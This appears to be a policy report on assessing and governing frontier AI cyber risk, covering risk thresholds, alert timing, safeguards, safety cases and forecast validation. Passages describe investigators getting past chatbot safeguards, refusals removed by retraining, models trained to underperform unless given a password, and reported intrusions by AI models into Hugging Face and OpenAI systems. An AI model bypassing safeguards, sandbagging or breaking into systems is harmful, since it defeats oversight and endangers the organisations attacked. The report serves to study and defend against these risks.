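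The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign its safety chapter must state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample company framework based mainly on this chapter. The sample defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures, which is circular. To judge whether a risk belongs in that tier, the company considers its test results, its threat models, and the scale and probability of harm. A company could therefore have a written criterion without putting a number on the risk it considers unacceptable. METR does not present the sample as good practice, and says it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels.

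British nuclear regulators set two risk thresholds rather than one, an upper threshold above which risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A government could do the same for AI, so that it doesn't treat a model just under the upper threshold as harmless.

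Assessors then have to connect the limit on harm to something they can measure before release. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks for this, with variables such as the quality of the malware a model writes. SaferAI's researchers proposed the same kind of network for estimating harm. Where data are scarce, assessors can treat an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary cases. If they count an estimate of 30 per cent as ten cases, three of them successes, and investigators then find 12 successes in 20 real cases, the combined estimate is (3 + 12) / 30, or 50 per cent. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, and expect researchers to begin with small networks that cover only a few thresholds.

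Suppose officials will accept at most a 1 per cent yearly chance that AI causes a £10 billion cyber disaster. A network might give these invented results:

| Model's cyber time horizon | Median estimate of the yearly chance | Chance that the true figure exceeds 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 hours | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 hours | 0.3% | 10% |
| 200 hours | 0.8% | 41% |
| 400 hours | 2% | 77% |

The median estimate stays under the limit until somewhere past 200 hours, but an official who wants to be 90 per cent sure of staying within the limit has to treat 100 hours as the dangerous level. The more uncertain the harm model's estimates are, the lower the capability threshold should be. The safety margin may need to be large, because human experts' and language models' estimates of the rise in risk differed more than tenfold in one ransom scenario.

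### The lead-time rule

A threshold at the dangerous level comes too late if the response takes time. Suppose capability doubles every *D* months and a response takes *L* months. A model at level *C* today will have successors at *C* × 2^(*L* / *D*) by the time the response is ready. That has to be no higher than the dangerous level, so officials must start when capability reaches

alert level = dangerous level / 2^(*L* / *D*)

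For a six-month response, the divisor is 2.4 if capability doubles every 4.7 months and 1.7 if it doubles every 8 months, the UK AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks. With the invented dangerous level of 100 hours, the alerts are:

| Time the response takes | Alert at a 4.7-month doubling time | Alert at an 8-month doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 86 hours | 92 hours |
| 6 months | 41 hours | 59 hours |
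| 24 months | 2.9 hours | 12.5 hours |

Different measures therefore need different alert levels. Suspending accounts can wait until a model is close to the dangerous level, but a two-year programme to rebuild hospital networks has to start well before then. The best models of spring 2026 could already do cyber tasks longer than three hours, so if progress follows the faster rate, a two-year programme that has not begun is late.

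*L* is the time from when a capability appears to when the defence works, including the wait for a test and for a minister's decision. If the group tests only every three months, a six-month response can take nine months, which lowers the alert threshold at the faster rate from 41 hours to about 27.

Test conditions matter even more. In the UK AISI's experiments, a larger token budget raised the time horizon about sevenfold. If the attacker in the harm model is well funded but the testers use the smaller budget, the alert will come nearly three doublings late, or 13 months at the faster rate.

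The rule is based on smooth growth, but horizons jump from one model to the next. A model with a 40-hour horizon would not set off the 41-hour alert, and a successor with a horizon four times as long would be far past the dangerous level. Testing models during training would help. The group would also need many more long tasks than the UK AISI has had, or it could not tell a 41-hour horizon from a 59-hour one.

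### Where measures cut the path to harm

An attacker can do damage with a model only if the model has the needed ability, the attacker gets access and obtains useful answers, and the attack works on its target. Governments and companies can intervene at each point.

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A model having a harmful ability, or being willing to use it | Less useful answers for legitimate users | Developers |
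| Safeguards | A harmful request getting a useful answer | Constant upkeep and wrongly refused requests | Developers, cloud companies |
| Limited or staged access | Attackers getting the model | Delay for everyone not on the list | Developers, governments |
| Security of model weights | Thieves copying the model | Secure sites and slower research | Developers, intelligence agencies |
| Patching and other defences | The attack working | Time of people who maintain software | Software makers, infrastructure operators, agencies |
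| Emergency response | Damage spreading | Staff and drills that may go unused | Governments, developers |

Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. The method also looks less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

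Training a model to refuse is cheaper but weaker, especially for an open-weight model, because users can often remove the refusals with further training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused the UK AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

### Safeguards under test

Safeguards around a closed model include filters that scan requests and answers, and staff who suspend suspicious accounts. These safeguards have improved a great deal where companies have concentrated their effort. The UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the newer model's safeguards. It has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

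The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested the safeguards of four widely used chatbots in spring 2026. GAO reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that all four gave investigators feasible information for planning an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards reacted every time, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The chatbots assembled existing information into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

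ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform. Four successes in four attempts are compatible with any success rate above about 47 per cent, and that calculation treats the four products as one. The test also cannot measure marginal risk, because it had no comparison group doing the same work unaided. The companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards. The result is still good evidence that in spring 2026 a determined person did not need rare skills to get past the safeguards then in place.

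This is consistent with the fortyfold improvement, which applied only to certain kinds of request. A group should therefore test safeguards separately for each danger in its risk register. It also has to repeat the tests because safeguards need continuous development and considerable resources, as GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) points out.

### How much time restriction buys

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that company thresholds mostly determine what a developer must do, and do little to specify which customers may use a dangerous capability. Staged release addresses this gap by giving a model first to people who will use it for defence. Its value depends on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

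The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the best public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 70 self-contained tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute puts more weight on the first comparison because it has only a few simulated networks. It made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But neither open model tested had matched the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and the institute does not predict when one will.

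Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

If safeguards and security keep attackers away from closed models, the gap of *G* months gives officials extra time, and they can replace *L* in the lead-time rule with *L* − *G*. With a six-month response, a four-month gap and the faster doubling time, the alert threshold rises from 41 hours to 74. With a seven-month gap, officials could wait until a closed model reached the dangerous level and still finish a month early. The extra time disappears if somebody steals the closed model. A restriction that lasts longer than the gap mainly hurts defenders, because by then attackers have an equivalent.

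Defenders also have to be able to use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, under Project Glasswing. By November, the project's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers, or about 4 per cent fixed, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If maintainers fixed those 217 at an even rate over seven months, fixing the rest at that pace would take about 13 years.

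The count may understate how well the programme works, since maintainers may fix the worst flaws first or forget to report a fix. But it suggests that a longer head start would achieve little unless somebody also paid for more people, or better tools, to write and install the patches. A list of unfixed flaws is also dangerous if it leaks.

Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, but withholding them means losing benefits that the UK AISI identifies, including privacy, low cost and research that needs access to the weights.

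American officials already restrict model releases without a public standard. ARI (2026) complains that the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria", and the NSA's test for covered models is classified. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

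### Theft, patching and emergencies

Every other restriction on a closed model depends on keeping its weights secure, because a thief gets the model without filters or account checks. There is little public evidence on how well weight security works, since companies seldom describe attempted thefts and may not notice successful ones. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to breaking into servers.

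A security audit that considered only human thieves would have missed the intrusions of summer 2026, which were carried out by AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Patching and other defences in society work against any attacker, whichever model they use. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an edge that may not last. The company sells the tools it wants defenders to use, but the narrow gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones supports its point. *After Mythos*, a playbook from the American think tank IAPS, proposes how to divide the work among government agencies. CISA and the NSA would use AI to test federal networks on a larger scale. The Energy Department's laboratories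 would help infrastructure operators find and fix flaws in industrial systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would set up an exchange through which companies could detect and stop hostile AI agents.

Emergency response limits the damage when everything else has failed. Jackson and colleagues recount how Anthropic's investigators identified a criminal with limited technical skills who had used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. Developers are well placed to spot such campaigns on their own servers, but this doesn't help the earlier victims unless the warning reaches others quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty covering incidents after a model's release, modelled on American practice in nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.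 Such a duty would be far less burdensome than withholding a model, but it would do nothing about an open-weight model running on a criminal's own machine.

### Layers that fail together

Companies often defend a model by combining several safeguards. If refusal training, a filter and account monitoring each let through 10 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the figures and conclude that one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. The correct calculation is

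chance of passing all three = *P*(passes A) × *P*(passes B, given A) × *P*(passes C, given A and B)

The simple multiplication works only if attackers who pass one layer are no more likely than others to pass the next. Suppose 5 per cent of attackers are experts who pass each layer 80 per cent of the time, and the rest pass each about 6 per cent of the time. Each layer still lets through about 10 per cent of attacks overall, but 2.6 per cent now pass all three, 26 times the 0.1 per cent that simple multiplication gives. In the worst case, the same trick, such as disguising the purpose of a request, defeats every layer, and 10 per cent of attacks get through.

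Layers are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. A filter checks the wording of a request, while an identity check verifies who sent it, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past both. Two filters built on the same language model are closer to one layer than two. Testers can measure how independent two layers are by collecting the attacks that beat the first and trying only those on the second. If a model's weights are published or stolen, all three layers are lost at once.

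### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. Operators must show why a platform is safe instead of following a checklist of rules. This approach suits frontier AI because a fixed checklist would soon be out of date.

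The author starts with one main claim, for example that offering a model through the company's servers keeps the yearly chance of a £10 billion cyber disaster below 1 per cent. Beneath it are smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A reviewer's job is to look for ways in which the evidence could be true and the claim false:

| Claim | Evidence (invented) | How a reviewer could attack it |
| --- | --- | --- |
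| The model cannot break into a defended network alone | It failed ten times out of ten | Ten failures allow a success rate of up to 26%. Run it more often, with better tools and a larger budget |
| Safeguards stop attackers from using it | Testers found no way round them in 40 hours | Bring in new testers, and try attacks that beat one layer on the others |
| Nobody can steal it | An audit approved the servers | Ask whether the audit covered employees and the model itself |
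| Staff will stop an attack under way | A drill took 20 minutes | Hold another on a Sunday without notice |

The reviewer should also ask what is missing. This case has no claim about people who combine the model with their own skills, who may be more dangerous than the model alone. The reviewer should then check whether the claims back one another up or the argument needs every one of them. If it needs all four, and the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, confidence in the whole argument could be as low as 80 per cent. A one-in-five chance that the argument fails matters far more than whether the estimated risk is 0.5 or 0.8 per cent.

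A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. Developers of AI models will face the same temptation after several releases without a disaster, and reviewers who depend on them for fees may not resist it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A government could strengthen these audits by choosing the auditors itself and rewarding them for the faults they find.

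### The cost of acting too early

Restricting a model early has its own risks. It keeps a useful model from defenders and can push customers towards open-weight models with weaker safeguards. If the danger never appears, officials may also be reluctant to act next time.

The lead-time rule takes no account of these costs, but a small extension does. Suppose a response takes six months, and the dangerous level will arrive in either 6 or 16 months. Having the measure in place before it is necessary costs £50 million a month in lost benefits, and being without it once the danger has arrived costs £450 million a month in expected damage (all invented). If officials start now and progress is slow, they waste £500 million. If they wait ten months and progress is fast, they lose £4.5 billion. Starting now is cheaper on average if the chance of fast progress exceeds

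cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late) = 50 / (50 + 450) = 10 per cent

How likely fast progress must be to justify a measure depends on what the measure costs. Practising an emergency plan a year too soon costs very little, so even a small chance of fast progress justifies it. Withholding a useful model might cost £450 million a month, in which case the chance would need to be at least 50 per cent. Officials can lower that cost by restricting only the dangerous uses, or by giving more defenders access as checks on them are completed.

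Governments can also delay a decision they could not reverse. If publishing a model's weights would be worth £50 million a month, waiting three months for better tests would cost £150 million. The delay is worthwhile if the tests have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a £4 billion mistake, because they would then save £200 million on average. A fourth month would need its own justification, so each restriction should have an end date and a list of the results that would justify lifting it sooner.

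## Checking whether the methods work

An assessment can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own check. A test may not measure the ability it is meant to measure, a second team may reach a different answer from the same evidence, a forecast may not come true, or officials may make no better decisions than they would have without the assessment.

| Question | Property | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
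| Does the test measure what it claims? | Construct validity | Run it on models whose abilities testers already know |
| Do results repeat? | Reliability | Have a second team redo the estimate without seeing the first |
| Do forecasts come true? | Predictive validity | Write forecasts down as probabilities and score them |
| Do decisions improve? | Decision value | Review past decisions, using only what officials knew at the time |

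### Models with known abilities

To find out whether a test can detect an ability, testers need some models that have it and some that lack it. They can make both by taking a model that cannot do a harmless task, training ten copies to do it, and leaving ten copies alone. They can also train some of the first ten to fail the task unless the prompt contains a password. A colleague who does not know which copies are which then runs the test.

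Suppose the test flags seven of the ten able copies and one of the ten others (invented figures). If testers thought the next model had an even chance of having the ability, a clean result lowers that chance only to

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25 per cent

A group that has never tried its methods on a copy of a model trained to underperform does not know how far to trust a test that finds no hidden ability. Even this exercise is limited, because a model that has learned to underperform by itself may hide an ability better than a copy that testers trained to do so.

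A valid test can still be a poor guide to the real world (researchers call this a lack of external validity). The problem is worst for weapons, because testers have to replace the dangerous task with a safe one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers first show that scores on the safe task predict scores on other, similar tasks. It gives the example of requiring the safe task to explain more than a quarter of the variation in scores on the others. That threshold is low, because almost three-quarters of the variation could still be unexplained.

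Vaccaro and colleagues also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter and then show that the true effect is smaller. The results of the 2025 biology laboratory trial, for instance, were compatible with models multiplying beginners' success rate by up to 2.6. That is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 were safe in beginners' hands if the smallest effect that matters is a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, but not if officials would worry about a doubling.

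### A second estimate

To check reliability, a group can give two teams the same test results, threat model and intelligence, and keep them apart until both have submitted an estimate. The teams then compare each factor in their estimates to find where they disagreed.

The gap between teams is also a direct check on the error range that each one reports. If pairs of teams typically differ by a factor of *k*, and their errors are independent, a single team is typically out by a factor of about

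*k*^(1/√2)

For a ninefold gap, that factor is 4.7. A team that calls its estimate "right to within a factor of two" is then overconfident, whichever team is closer to the truth. A small gap is less informative, because people with the same training and data make the same mistakes.

Repeating every estimate would be expensive, so it makes sense to repeat only those that could change a decision. Governments can also share the work. The American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 jointly, and they could learn more about how reliable their methods are by testing the next such model separately before comparing results. Sarma and colleagues want several institutions to subject influential AI forecasting models to the kind of adversarial scrutiny that climate models get, so that the scrutiny does not depend on any one institution.

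### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In this invented example, three people forecast the same ten events. Four of the five likely events happened, and so did one of the five unlikely ones.

| Forecaster | Likely events | Unlikely events | Brier score |
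| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Bold | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The careful forecaster is well calibrated, because 80 per cent of the events given an 80 per cent chance happened. The bold forecaster is overconfident. The undecided forecaster gave every event a 50 per cent chance and is also perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten events happened, but these forecasts are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. A group should therefore look at both calibration and the Brier score.

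If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first part is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

A group must make many forecasts to learn how reliable it is. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 38 to 96 per cent, whereas 80 out of 100 narrow the range to between 71 and 87 per cent. Six big predictions a year are too few to show whether a group is calibrated. It needs dozens of small ones, such as whether a named company will fix a certain flaw by March, or whether the next open-weight model will complete a certain cyber range. It should also score a simple rule, such as "the trend continues", on the same questions, because individual forecasters in the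 2022 tournament did no better than such rules.

### Ten quiet years

Scoring works badly for catastrophes. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and another puts it at 5 per cent, and ten years pass without one. The first analyst gave that outcome a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, and the second gave it 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. The evidence favours the first analyst by a ratio of

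0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an event at 1 per cent, another puts it at 5 per cent, and ten years pass without the event. An official who began by trusting the two equally should now give the first analyst a 60 per cent chance of being right. It would take about 56 years without the event for the odds in the first analyst's favour to reach ten to one. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of forecasts, doesn't help much either. If the true chance is 5 per cent, an analyst who says 1 per cent will score on average only 0.0016 worse than one who says 5 per cent.

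People often infer too much from short periods without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 50 per cent, the first two months after a launch would pass without one 89 per cent of the time. In spring 2026, for example, some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

Murray and colleagues note that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate their risk models. They make an exception for biological weapons, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies to the past, before AI models could help much with such attacks.

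The practical answer is to score the steps that happen often. Suppose the two analysts are estimating the chance that hackers cause a national blackout (all figures invented):

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts on power companies a year | 100 | 100 |
| Attacker gets into the company's network | 10% | 50% |
| Attacker then reaches the control systems | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker then causes a blackout | 1% | 1% |
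| Expected blackouts a year | 0.01 | 0.05 |

They disagree only about how often attackers get in. If one of the next ten attempts succeeds, the evidence favours A by about 40 to 1. At 100 attempts a year, ten attempts take about five weeks.

This works because A and B disagree about a step that happens often. If they agreed on everything except the last step, and put its probability at 1 and 5 per cent, they would see only about one relevant case a year. Ten years without a blackout would again give a ratio of 1.5. A group has to study a step like that in a simulation, where it can repeat the attack as often as it likes, though the simulation may differ from a real power company. It helps to ask the analysts which step they disagree about before collecting any data.

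### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators had the same problem in the 1970s, and their response is unusually well documented. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which used fault trees and event trees to calculate the risk from nuclear power. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and gave its results an uncertainty of a factor of five. After misgivings in Congress, the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study.

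Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". They were sure that a factor of five was too small, but had no better figure to offer. They also could not tell whether the central estimates were too high or too low, because the study had erred in both directions. It had dealt poorly with single causes that disable several parts at once, which made the risk look smaller, and had ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the risk look larger.

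One calculation shows how a range can end up too narrow. The study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. If each rod fails once in 10,000 times and failures are independent, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affects all three rods, the chance is one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and thought it better to report only upper and lower bounds when data are so scarce.

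They had other complaints. The team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to about 100, without increasing the uncertainty to account for differences between reactors. Outside experts had difficulty checking the report because they could hardly trace a calculation through it. The executive summary, the only part most policymakers read, played down both the uncertainty and the possible consequences.

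Defenders of the study disputed part of this. Lewis and colleagues had been unable to say whether the central estimate was too high or too low, but *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that it was most likely 12 times too high. It also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, and so agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the study was overconfident.

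In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or accident sequences, as long as they took the criticisms into account.

Ten weeks later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and the reactor began to lose coolant. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core. Later inspections found that about half of the core had melted.

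The accident counts for or against the study depending on which event is compared with its estimates. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was 2 per cent, and at the top of its range the chance was about 10 per cent, so a melt was a surprise. But *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, from the Los Alamos laboratory, found that the study's probability for a small release of radioactivity was consistent with what happened. The presidential inquiry's report, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), went further and said the study's own figures implied that an accident like this one should have been expected by then. In any case, one accident is too little evidence to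 settle whether the study's estimates were right.

The study's finding about leaks was more useful than its total. It found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do as much damage. It did not predict that operators would turn off pumps they needed, as a later NRC history points out, but it did identify the right class of accident. The regulator kept concentrating on large leaks. The study failed on the fourth question in the table above, whether decisions improved, because the people who had paid for it did not use it.

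They also had a warning from a real reactor. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake with the cooling. The plant was running at 9 per cent power and suffered no serious harm, but an engineer at the manufacturer wrote in a memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. Nobody told other plants what their operators should do. The NRC collected a huge number of incident reports but, the Kemeny Commission found, had no systematic way of searching them for danger signs. An NRC publication had listed the Davis-Besse incident as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators did.

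### Counting near misses

Lewis and colleagues had recommended analysing near misses as they occurred, and the NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each reported event, analysts calculate the chance that it would have led to damage to the reactor core. A stuck valve with every backup working might score one in a million, and a fire that disables most of the backups might score one in ten.

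According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts examined 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 of them scored above one in a million. Of these, 26 scored above one in 1,000 and three above one in ten. A regulator that studied only meltdowns would have had one case to learn from in that period, instead of 262.

Adding up the scores and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often cores will be damaged. The NRC's first estimate, for 1969 to 1979, was as high as 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year. That is about 90 times the study's figure for a core melt, though core damage is a broader category. Three major events contributed to the estimate, and the method was controversial enough that the NRC (1983) asked the American Statistical Association and others to review it. Using near misses does not entirely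 remove the original difficulty, because analysts need a model to score them, and the model can be wrong.

An AI assessment group could begin a similar list now. It would include cases where a model leaves its test environment, a safeguard fails in use, or someone tries to steal model weights. For each case, analysts would estimate how likely serious harm would have been if the model had been more capable, the target more fragile or the staff slower to notice. The group should record what the people and the model did as well as which part malfunctioned, because "misconfigured network" would be as incomplete a description of the 2026 test incidents as "valve malfunction" was of Davis-Besse.

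Other lessons from the reactor study also apply to AI. Stated ranges tend to be too narrow, rankings are more reliable than totals, and a summary can undo careful work in the body of a report. In 1990 the NRC published a new study of five plants, using over 15 years of new data, and got results similar to those of 1975, with the plants looking somewhat safer. That result is less reassuring for AI. Reactors change slowly enough for an old estimate to be checked against years of new data, but an AI model may be obsolete within a year. Unlike a reactor's parts, a model may also try to get around its safety system.

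### What a group would have said about Mythos

A retrospective test applies a method using only information from before a chosen date, then compares the result with what happened afterward. The hard part is keeping knowledge of the outcome from influencing the result. To limit that influence, a group can work from archived documents or ask an AI model whose training data end before the chosen date.

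Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, makes a good test case. Suppose that in December 2025 a group had taken the UK AISI's latest doubling time, 8 months, and started from Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes. For April 2026 it would have forecast about 29 minutes. With the 4.7-month figure that the institute reached in February, the forecast would have been 45 minutes. Mythos Preview then solved every task in the suite that takes an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. If its true horizon was eight hours, the forecasts were too low by factors of about 16 and 11. (The reconstruction is rough, as it starts from a single model that may have been below the trend.)

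The institute had described its 8-month figure as an upper bound, so the figure was not strictly wrong. But a forecast that gives only an upper bound is of little use to a hospital that needs to know how soon to act.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a different measure and found a smaller surprise. The June review combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Nobody could have built this index in 2025, because some of the benchmarks that revealed the jump, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out later. Both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older benchmarks.

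It is much less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on older models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

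A group could settle this with an experiment that gives an old model and a new one the same budget to search software containing flaws the testers know about but have not published. The group would then count what each model finds and the hours people spend checking the results.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to an earlier notable jump in February, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a group that updated its forecast monthly would have had some warning of Mythos. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and a renewed ability to make models larger, though he thinks that ability was itself effectively a break. If he is right, a group that tracked the size of models in training would have made a better forecast than one that only extrapolated from test scores.

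So the methods of 2025 would have got the direction right but the size badly wrong, and they would have had no good way to measure half of the question. Because this is only one case, a group should run the same test on every major release, including those that bring little change. Otherwise, a method that always predicted a leap would look very accurate, as it would have in April 2026.

### What happened next

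Capability forecasts can come true without any harm following, so the group also needs data on attacks. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access. They used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

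Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate in October was almost eight times the rate in the spring.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent. Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the latest flaws.

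How do the predictions compare?

- In spring, the UK AISI saw a "growing potential" for tangible risks that British organisations would have to deal with in the coming months. The rise since September fits this, but so would almost anything else, because the statement contained no number.
- In the SaferAI risk models, the number of attempts per criminal group was never the main way in which AI raised losses. The British centre's description of cheaper and more persistent attacks suggests that it may now be. This is the most useful of the three comparisons, because the analysts can go back and change a specific factor.
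- Someone who read that Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting flaws might have expected attackers to exploit a larger share of them. They have not so far. Anthropic restricted the model, and AI has also added a great many flaws to the total that may not be worth attacking.

A fourth comparison is between the lag of open-weight models and the timing of attacks. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and attacks rose from August to November 2026, four to seven months after April. A group should not count this match as a successful forecast unless somebody wrote it down in April. The open models tested by July had not caught up with Mythos Preview, so the attackers were probably using weaker ones.

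### Was it AI?

None of these figures shows how much of the rise AI caused. Breach reports also go up when a law changes, when companies get better at noticing intrusions, or when a widely used product turns out to have a serious flaw. Defenders' AI tools may also uncover breaches that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier.

Comparing types of incident can help separate a real rise in attacks from better reporting. Suppose reports of hacking rise from 200 to 800 a month, while reports of lost laptops and misdirected letters, which AI doesn't cause, rise from 100 to 150. Better reporting might explain a 1.5-fold rise in both, but that leaves a 2.7-fold rise in hacking (4 divided by 1.5) that needs another explanation. The comparison fails if something other than AI affected hacking alone, such as a new duty to report it, so investigators should also look for direct traces of AI use. Developers'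 logs can show which attacks used their models, and captured tools sometimes contain the attacker's prompts, but neither source covers a careful criminal who runs an open model on their own computer.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a group warns that a flaw will close hospitals, and the hospitals fix the flaw and stay open, the forecast will seem wrong. Forecasters could therefore get very poor Brier scores because people acted on their warnings.

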